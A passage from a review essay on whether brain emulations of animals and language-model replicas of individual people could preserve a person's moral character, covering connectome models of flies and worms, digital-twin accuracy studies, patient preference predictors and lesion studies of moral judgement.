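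The assessment also describes how an upload's values might change without editing or selection. Most brain models so far keep synapse strengths fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories. A lasting upload would need rules for how its synapses change over hours and days, and small molecular differences seem to affect those rules in living brains. Antidepressants, for example, alter how people process emotion. An upload with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then diverge from the original person, much as someone might change after years on a drug. Ingrid's upload could pass every test of her character on its first day and still become someone else, because new experiences would change it differently from how they would have changed her.

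## Emulations of animal brains

Nobody can test the character of Ingrid's upload until somebody builds it, but researchers have built working models of much smaller brains. These models give some idea of how much behaviour a brain's wiring can reproduce and how much the builders have to add.

### From a brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of as many of the living animal's neurons as they can, usually by filming fluorescent markers that brighten when a cell is active. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100.

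The finished connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the connectome does not give the strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to measure these, take them from earlier studies, guess them, or adjust them until the model behaves correctly.

Many models use a drastically simplified cell called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has no shape, only a voltage. Impulses from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between impulses it drifts back to a resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the cell fires an impulse of its own and starts again. In a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is:

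*W* × *s*ⱼ × *A*ᵢⱼ

*A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is one constant for the entire brain. In an example with invented numbers, each synapse moves the voltage by 0.25 millivolts and a neuron fires at 6 millivolts above rest. One impulse through 20 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by 5 millivolts, which is not enough. A second impulse immediately afterwards raises it to nearly 10, and the neuron fires unless an inhibitory neuron with 20 synapses has just lowered the voltage by 5.

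Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, *W*. They adjusted it until 100 impulses a second in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. These predictions were mainly about feeding and cleaning the antennae. The result is impressive because a single adjustable number leaves little room for fitting so many findings by accident. The wiring seems to determine much of what happens, at least in these circuits.

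The last step is to give the model a simulated or robotic body. Events in the body's surroundings activate sensory neurons, the model's output moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses detect next. Researchers can then compare the behaviour with that of the living animal, and the model's internal activity with recordings they did not use to build it.

Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to have an accurate connectome and varied cell types, but each cell can be as simple as the one described above. They count a model as covering the whole brain if it has 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume (the full text of their survey says 90% of the neurons). They separately grade models on plasticity, meaning how far connections change with experience, and on neuromodulation. They require neither, so a model could qualify as an emulation without being able to learn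 anything.

### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | all, in about ten maps | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% | about 1 million |
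| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% | hundreds |

The worm should be an easy case for emulation, since scientists published its wiring in 1986. An open project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. The best model in the survey, BAAIWorm, has 136 of the worm's neurons and 96 simulated muscles, and it crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It does not reproduce the rest of the worm's behaviour, such as learning which smells go with food.

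One reason for the slow progress is that signals in a worm do not travel only through synapses. A team stimulated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Activity often spread differently from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them. They also report that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model of "the worm" may therefore be a poor model of any particular worm, which would be a serious defect in a technology for copying individuals.

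The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain at work, though usually at about one frame a second, which is far too slow to catch single nerve impulses. One team built a simulated larva that sees the scenery drift past and swims to hold its position, then put the model into a robot, which held its position in moving water. Another team recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours and is now mapping the same larva's connectome. Very few projects have done both in the same individual, but copying a particular mind would require something similar.

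That approach is limited in the mouse because tissue scatters light, which obscures cellular detail below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mouse will have to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. The problem is worse for humans. With present methods, Ingrid's laboratory could follow only a few hundred of her 86 billion neurons individually.

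Computers can already run networks as large as a human brain. A Chinese team simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. After training, the model's predictions of how people would rate emotional pictures correlated with their actual ratings at 0.655. But the team inferred the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing a huge number of neurons, so the model does not reproduce any individual's wiring. The picture results show only that its outputs resemble people's ratings.

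### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. The fly follows a trail of taste towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement and describes the fly as a combination of existing models.

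The brain is Shiu's model, with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan. The computer works out the brain's response to the current sensory input, simulates 15 milliseconds of movement, and passes the new sensory input back to the brain. This happens about 67 times per simulated second, which Eon admits may be too slow for some behaviours.

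When virtual dust settles on the fly, for example, the program activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Activity spreads through the connectome to certain descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Biologists already knew that these neurons trigger grooming. When they become active in the model, a separate program moves the forelegs over the antennae.

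A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon reads only a few outputs. Two neurons control turning, another controls forward speed, and a motor neuron for the proboscis controls feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The leg movements come from controllers trained separately to imitate a real fly's walk. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the fly's walk, the most lifelike thing in the video, did not come from the brain model.

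The company lists other limits. The simulated visual system is "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The brain model can respond to a looming threat, but the team has not yet given the body an escape response. The simulated neurons lack the branching structure and varied ion channels of real ones. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon Systems also warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

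It is debatable whether the brain model meets even the survey's minimum for an emulation. It has a real connectome, nearly all the brain's neurons and suitable timing. But as Mineault points out, Shiu's model gives every neuron the same threshold, time constant and other properties, so the only variety is in what each cell connects to and whether it excites or inhibits. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not a "full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. (He is also one of the five authors of the brain emulation survey, which discloses that he holds shares in Eon.)

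### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a reply, *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they gave a simulated fly the brain of a roundworm. Roundworms have no legs and move by wriggling, so their brains are not wired for walking.

The fly's body had 148 sensors reporting the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detected. The signals then spread through a model of all 302 of the worm's neurons. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The group trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that rewarded it for matching the recorded steps of real flies.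 They did not train the worm's connections.

The model walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues nevertheless call it scientifically meaningless because, in their view, the worm's connectome merely supplied a rich enough mixture of signals, and all the learning took place in the added network. They conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behavior without being faithful to its biology.

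This shows that a virtual animal can move like the real thing without containing a good copy of its brain. The criticism applies less exactly to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. On Eon's account, the controllers could already walk, so no trained network was extracting a walk from the connectome. The brain model only determined when to turn, groom or eat. Shiu's earlier comparisons with living flies are some evidence that it does parts of this the way a real fly's brain does, and the video adds very little to that evidence.

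The journal *eLife* published the worm-fly paper in August 2026 with its referees' comments. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid, but the referees found gaps. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. One referee pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Another asked whether the method would work for non-rhythmic tasks, such as navigating by sight, and how the group would have known the model was worthless if they had not deliberately built it that way.

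### Telling a copy from a puppet

The referees suggested replacing the connectome with a random network, or shuffling its connections. If a model learns to walk with the fly's real wiring and also with that wiring shuffled, the walking is no evidence that the wiring is right. If the shuffled version fails, or does much worse after the same training, the real wiring must be contributing something. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell.

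Researchers can also interfere with the model and the animal in the same way and compare the effects. If silencing a certain neuron stops a living fly from extending its proboscis, silencing its counterpart should stop the virtual one. Shiu and colleagues compared feeding and grooming in this way. This is a harder test than resemblance, because a model that produces the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism will probably respond differently from the animal to the same interference. Testing behaviour that the model wasn't trained to produce is also useful, as is comparing its internal activity with recordings from living animals.

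None of these tests is conclusive by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues note that quite different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar activity, so a model can match a large body of data and still have the wrong mechanism. Each further test rules out some wrong mechanisms, but only for the behaviours it covers.

The same problem could arise with a human upload. Suppose the laboratory's scan of Ingrid is poor and her emulated brain produces only noise. To get it to talk, the engineers attach a language model and train it to turn the brain's activity into the sort of text Ingrid wrote. The training could succeed whatever the brain was doing, leaving the laboratory with a replica that has a useless emulation attached. The replica might well convince her daughter. The engineers could test for this by replacing Ingrid's scan with Viktor's without retraining the language model. If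 the voice still sounded like Ingrid and still disapproved of theft, her morals were coming from the language model.

### The 2026 maps and the models that followed

Eon's model covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which is partly why it needs hand-picked outputs and ready-made controllers. New maps that include the nerve cord should help. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons, and the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *Nature* had published another map of a fly's whole nervous system in June. The Transmitter's *Local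 circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes that map as evidence that many local circuits share the control of behaviour, which is a further reason to doubt that a few neurons from the brain can substitute for the whole system.

Berg and colleagues compared the male fly's brain map with a female brain and found 8,069 types of neuron that were the same in both, 138 that differed between the sexes, 289 that only the male had and 71 that only the female had. The differences were concentrated in the higher centres of the brain, while the parts that deal with sensation and movement were largely alike. A male and a female fly might therefore walk in the same way but differ in the circuits that affect what they walk towards.

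Within days of the map's publication, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that the fly had trained on one track and could not play others. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, as in the worm-fly experiment, or altered the connectome itself during training. Getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself remains a research problem.

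Training a connectome is one way to get the right behaviour from the wrong wiring. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) removes that possibility by leaving the connectome untrained. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators replace the fly's own, but that coordination needs stand-ins. If that difference holds up, it suggests that present models capture simple responses better than the overall organisation of behaviour.

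### What the models leave out

A hungry fly and a well-fed fly respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon Systems notes that a fly's responses also depend on arousal, mating, recent experience and learning, and that its own model largely lacks these. Shiu's model includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin but represents them as ordinary excitatory cells, which leaves out the wider chemical effects that worried Mandelbaum. Experiments have examined whether drugs that act on these chemicals change people's moral choices.

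Suppose the laboratory made Ingrid's upload by the same method. Experience changes synapses, so the upload's wiring might still hold traces of the night she decided to report her friend. But its synapses would be fixed, as in most brain models so far, so it could not learn a new rule about controlled drugs. Part of Ingrid's honesty was how she acted when she was tired, frightened or under stress. The upload could never be in those states, so its behavior could not show whether her honesty would survive them.

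These omissions also affect how people should treat the models. One Reddit user suggested that people posting fly videos were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly, which is plainly right given how the demonstrations work, and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The second claim is very probably right about these models, though it depends on disputed theories of consciousness as well as on facts about software. Sandberg's rule of treating an emulated animal like the original would become harder to dismiss if later models had hunger, fear and something that worked like pain.

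Flies fight over food, court one another and imitate other flies' choice of mates, but there is no reason to think that they can grasp why an act is wrong. Even a perfect emulation of a fly would therefore not show that Ingrid's moral understanding could survive copying.

Animal models could test the narrower question of whether a copy keeps an individual's lasting tendencies. Genetically identical flies differ in how often they turn left or right, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that these habits persist for days. Researchers could measure one fly's habit, map its nervous system, and see whether the resulting model matched that habit more reliably than models of the fly's siblings did. They could also test for memory, because male flies remember being rejected by a female. If a model of a rejected male courted less eagerly than a model of an unrejected one, the scan would have captured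 something the animal had learned.

Mice would make a better test. Even genetically identical mice differ in anxiety and sociability, and mothers build nests and fetch stray pups. A model that preserved one mother's attentiveness to her pups would preserve something at least distantly related to a moral disposition. That experiment is a long way off, since just 0.2% of a mouse's brain was mapped in 2025.

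## Software replicas of individual people

A company could make a replica of a person today from a general-purpose language model and enough of that person's words. The simplest way is to put the person's emails, diary or questionnaire answers into the prompt, the text a model reads before it responds, and tell the model to answer as that person would. This doesn't change the model, so a different prompt could make it imitate someone else. The other way is to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the person's material so that it becomes more likely to give answers like theirs.

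Neither method copies anything in Ingrid's brain. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park, who has built over a thousand replicas at Stanford, compared them to a good friend or a therapist who can predict how someone would answer a question. The comparison is apt because a friend can correctly guess Ingrid's opinion of euthanasia by using what they understand about her and filling any gaps with what people like her usually think. A language model fills such gaps with what it has learned about people in general.

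### Two hours with an interviewer

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues made replicas of 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding follow-up questions. The script began with the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as family, race and policing. To make each replica, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt. The participants and their replicas took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire and five economic games.

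People do not always agree with themselves, so the participants took the tests again two weeks later. The main score, normalized accuracy, divides the replica's rate of agreement with the person by the person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers. On the survey, the replicas chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, and the people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time:

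68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The replicas therefore scored 0.85, meaning that they were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, not that they matched 85% of the answers. Random guessing would match 27.03% of the answers, because most questions had only a few options, and would score about 0.33. Replicas that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14 to the score of a crude stereotype.

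A score of 1 is not the maximum either. Suppose a dilemma is so close that Ingrid gives her usual answer only 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will agree if both are the usual one (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are the unusual one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so her consistency is 68%. A replica that always gave her usual answer would match her 80% of the time, more often than she matches herself, and would score 80 ÷ 68, or about 1.18.

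People's moral judgements can be unsteady. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the cases in three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. Some seemed to be simplifying their rule as they went along, while others seemed erratic. A replica's builders would want to copy the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they could not tell the two apart from a list of choices.

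Park and colleagues have since revised their study under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. With the interview alone, it matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than the 2024 replicas had managed on a slightly different set of questions. Adding people's questionnaire answers, minus the ones under test, helped more. In a comparison of 200 participants, these better-informed replicas agreed with the person 73% of the time, against 61% for replicas built from demographics and 80% for the people themselves. (Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.)

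According to the revision, the interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, the model could infer the answer from the interview, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, it presumably relied mostly on general information about people.

### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making replicas, which they call digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, background and economic choices. The first twins made from these answers looked about as accurate as Park's, scoring 72% against 82% for people repeating the same tasks, a ratio of 0.88. But many of the tasks were famous experiments that could have been described in the language model's training data.

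Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, some based on unpublished material, and asked the twins the same questions. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the twins distinguish one person from another.

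| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's own answers were barely more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their answers correlated better with those of the real people, though still weakly. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people of similar background rate themselves 2 and 4 on some scale. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from personal answers might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers is in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

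The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so two people's twins would probably resemble each other more than the two people do. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

Group averages can be much easier to predict, at least on familiar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. A model could achieve this high correlation by reflecting widely shared judgments, such as that murder is worse than queue-jumping, without being able to distinguish one person's moral views from another's. On Peng's newer questions, even the twins' average missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation,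 so a whole population of twins estimated the human average about as accurately as a sample of ten people would.

A simulated group can also behave realistically even when its individual members do not. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a version of Llama 4 with people playing a cooperation game in a network. The model reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but not the variety among the human players or the way their choices depended on what others did.

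The results from Park's revision are much more encouraging than Peng's, and a better language model may be part of the reason. But Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, without much improvement. The tests also differed, because Park's best replicas had been given a person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng's were tested on new topics. Peng's results are therefore the better guide to how a replica would handle an unfamiliar moral problem.

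### Dilemmas, games and values

Few studies have tested whether replicas can predict an individual's moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this using the decisions of 132 people, who had each chosen between pairs of kidney patients 40 times. The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. The models were right 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing a person's earlier choices produced little or no systematic improvement.

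The 20 example choices contained enough information for better predictions. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, learned from them and predicted 77% of the rest. A small neural network reached 82%. The language models had no interview to work from, and they were the leading ones of 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better. Even so, on this narrow task, simple programs with no knowledge of the world replicated people's choices much better than the language models did.

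The economic games come closer to testing conduct, because the human players could win real money. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the 2024 study, the replicas' choices had a normalized correlation of 0.66 with people's choices. But Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across the questions each person answered, and there were only five games. A replica could therefore score fairly well just by giving more in the games where people in general give more.

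In Park's revision, replicas built from a two-hour interview missed people's choices in economic games by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those that also had the questionnaires missed by 0.29. Replicas built from demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The interview and questionnaires therefore did not improve predictions of how a particular person would treat others when money was involved. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

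Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour when there is something to gain. The direction of the errors fits this, since the prompted replicas in the games leaned too far towards the choice that earned the most money. In Peng's surveys, the twins were often more high-minded than the people, more inclined to say that others are fair and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The twins were also worse at telling people apart on questions where some answers make a person look good, as is often the case with moral questions.

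There is even less evidence from value questionnaires. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gives language models a standard 40-item questionnaire about values and a game that pits self-interest against charity, but it simulates populations rather than particular people. Toubia and colleagues collected individuals' empathy scores and their choices in dictator, trust and ultimatum games, but they used this data to build the twins, so they could not also use it to test them.

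### What a matching answer would show

Even if a better replica matched Ingrid on every dilemma anyone put to it, it might understand very little about those dilemmas. The small neural network, for example, predicted most of the kidney choices people made from a few numbers about each patient, without any understanding of what a kidney is or why anyone would want one. It would fail all of Hills's tests of moral understanding.

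A language model could at least give reasons, but they might not be Ingrid's. She might choose the younger of two patients because he has small children, while her replica chooses him because most people prefer the young. An examiner could detect this difference by changing the facts. If the young patient were childless and the older one had a family, Ingrid would choose the older patient, but the replica would still choose the younger. Agreement across many such variations would be good evidence that the replica had captured the structure of her reasoning, though it might still lack her feelings.

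Temptation is harder to test. Ingrid lost a friend when she reported the stolen morphine, but her replica risks nothing by saying it would do the same. To answer correctly, it would have to predict how strongly loyalty or money would influence Ingrid without feeling that influence itself, and the games suggest that present replicas are bad at this.

The scoring method would not reveal the problem, because it compares a replica's answers with the person's own answers. If Ingrid sincerely tells the interviewer that she would report any thief, but would keep quiet to protect her daughter, a replica that gave her answer would get full marks despite being wrong about what she would do. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes further gaps in the 2024 study. The researchers did not ask people who knew the participants well to judge the replicas, test whether judges could tell replica from person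 in conversation, or follow the pairs over time. A study of conduct would be more useful here. Researchers could interview hospital staff, ask each person's replica whether that person would report a colleague's mistake, and wait to see who did.

### Speaking for patients

The most developed proposal for using replicas as moral stand-ins comes from medicine. Suppose Ingrid has had a severe stroke and cannot communicate, and her doctors need to know whether to keep her on a ventilator. Few people leave written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that these often fail to cover the situation at hand. The decision then usually falls to a relative. In many countries, doctors ask the relative for a "substituted judgment", the choice the patient would have made.

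Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which they were wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says they do no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the review if most of the choices were between accepting and refusing a treatment, because guessing would then be wrong about half the time.

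In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor of patients' treatment preferences. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and doctors would use the results to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that this would decide a patient's treatment by what other people want. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a replica of the patient in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient's own life, producing what their later defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, calls a "digital psychological twin".

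Peng's results cast doubt on this plan. If a twin with hundreds of personal answers is no more accurate than one with 14 demographic facts, the personalized predictor might be no more accurate than Rid and Wendler's, only more personal in manner. That would be worse in one way, since Ingrid's daughter would be more likely to trust a voice that sounded like her mother's. Peng's twins were not built from emails and medical records, so the predictor Earp and colleagues propose might do better, but somebody would have to show this before a hospital relied on it.

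*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises another objection, stated in its title, to personalized patient preference predictors (P4s). For example, if Ingrid clearly wrote that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, her daughter can read the message and needs no replica. If Ingrid never mentioned anything of the kind, the replica's answer is a guess. In a case between these two, Ingrid might have left dozens of hints in twenty years of emails, and a language model could find and combine them overnight, which her daughter could not. A system that only showed the daughter those passages might be better still, because she could see what the advice was based on.

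According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict. A replica trained on what Ingrid wrote in good health might accurately reproduce a fear of disability that she would have lost after living with a disability for a month. Relatives face the same difficulty, so this is a reason for caution about any prediction, whether the daughter's or the replica's. No research has yet shown which of them predicts better.

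Substituted judgment combines a factual claim about what the patient would have chosen with a moral claim that others should act on it. Even a replica that predicted perfectly could help only with the factual claim. Earp and colleagues hope that a predictor would relieve relatives who agonize over having sole responsibility for the decision. It might, if they treated its prediction as one piece of evidence. But if the patient's daughter disagreed with the replica and the doctors followed it anyway, they would still have to answer to her for the decision, because the replica could not be held accountable.

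## Moral abilities after brain injury and dementia

Patients with brain damage are a better guide than replicas to what an imperfect copy of Ingrid's brain might lack. A company can build a replica only from what she said and wrote, so its mistakes are little help here. Some patients have lost one moral ability and kept others, which suggests that the abilities depend on partly different brain processes. A copying error might also remove one ability and spare the rest.

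Suppose a man with a head injury can explain why theft is wrong but no longer feels guilty when he steals. Guilt may depend on a part of the brain that is not needed for explaining why theft is wrong, or it may be more fragile, so that almost any serious injury would weaken it first. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by finding patients with a different injury who still feel guilty when they steal but can no longer explain why theft is wrong.

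### The dying crewman

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the front of the brain near the midline, weakens social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six adults who had damage to this area on both sides of the brain after tumour surgery or a burst blood vessel. A psychologist rated five as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Yet the patients' intelligence was generally normal (one had an IQ of 143), and earlier research indicated that such patients still know social and moral rules.

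These six patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the proposed action. Some scenarios had no moral content, and some involved only indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. Thirteen were difficult choices about harming someone directly, usually to save more lives. In one, the reader is the captain of a submarine beneath an iceberg. An explosion has destroyed most of the oxygen and left one crew member dying of his wounds. The others can survive only if the captain shoots him.

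The patients usually said yes to dilemmas of this kind. Their odds of doing so were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the people with other brain damage. They gave normal answers when the harm was indirect, and like nearly everyone else, they rejected plainly selfish and cruel acts, such as abandoning a baby because it was a burden.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew. Rules against harming people are enough to protect the baby. In the submarine case, a rule against killing conflicts with a rule about saving as many people as possible, and the patients lacked the horror that makes many people hesitate to shoot. Six patients is a very small sample, and the difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance. But on each of the 13 dilemmas, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison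 group said yes. The result does not show that the patients were wrong, since many utilitarians would shoot the crewman too.

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories. The men had poor memories after an autoimmune illness but could reason normally. They usually refused to harm one person to save several, so they would typically answer no to the captain's question.

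The patients said afterwards that they had gone by gut feeling. Most of the 11 healthy men said they had pictured the scene vividly and thought about the lives they would save, and some had worked out general rules, such as that a soldier who was dying anyway could be sacrificed. People with hippocampal damage have difficulty imagining scenes, and McCormick and colleagues think the patients therefore could not picture the survivors clearly enough to overcome their horror at the killing. The patients' skin also showed stronger signs of emotional arousal, but this was true even when they read about harvesting turnips, so it may have had little to do with morality.

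### The trouble with healthy people

McCormick and colleagues found a striking contrast between their patients, who answered yes 33.8% of the time, and the earlier group, who did so 70.5% of the time. The healthy volunteers in the two studies differed nearly as much. In the earlier study, the ventromedial patients' odds of answering yes were about 2.39 to 1, which is 4.7 times the odds for healthy people. The healthy people's odds were therefore about 0.51 to 1, or roughly 34%.

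| Group | "Yes" to the 13 hard dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage (Koenigs and colleagues) | 70.5% |
| Healthy people in the same study | about 34% (calculated from the odds) |
| Hippocampal damage (McCormick and colleagues) | 33.8% |
| Healthy men in the same study | 65.0% |

The men with hippocampal damage answered much like the healthy people in the earlier study, and the healthy men answered much like the ventromedial patients. The two groups of patients still differed from their own comparison groups in opposite directions, so the two injuries may well have opposite effects. But nobody could identify either injury from a person's answers alone. If Ingrid's upload said it would shoot the crewman, the laboratory could not tell whether anything was wrong without knowing what Ingrid would have said.

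The hippocampal result also needs to be replicated. McCormick and colleagues mention a study of people with amnesia that found no such reluctance to do harm, though the participants judged what was morally acceptable rather than saying what they would do. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* reports nearly the opposite of the hippocampal result in people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder common among heavy drinkers. They judged the actions in moral dilemmas less harshly than healthy people did and gave less mature reasons, especially about their own behaviour. Those with the poorest reasoning also tended to report more delinquency before they fell ill, so the disease may not have caused all of their moral difficulties.

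### A poisoner who picks up the sugar

In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine patients with ventromedial damage and 15 other people to rate acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). For example, a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee because she thinks it is sugar, or puts in sugar because she thinks it is poison.

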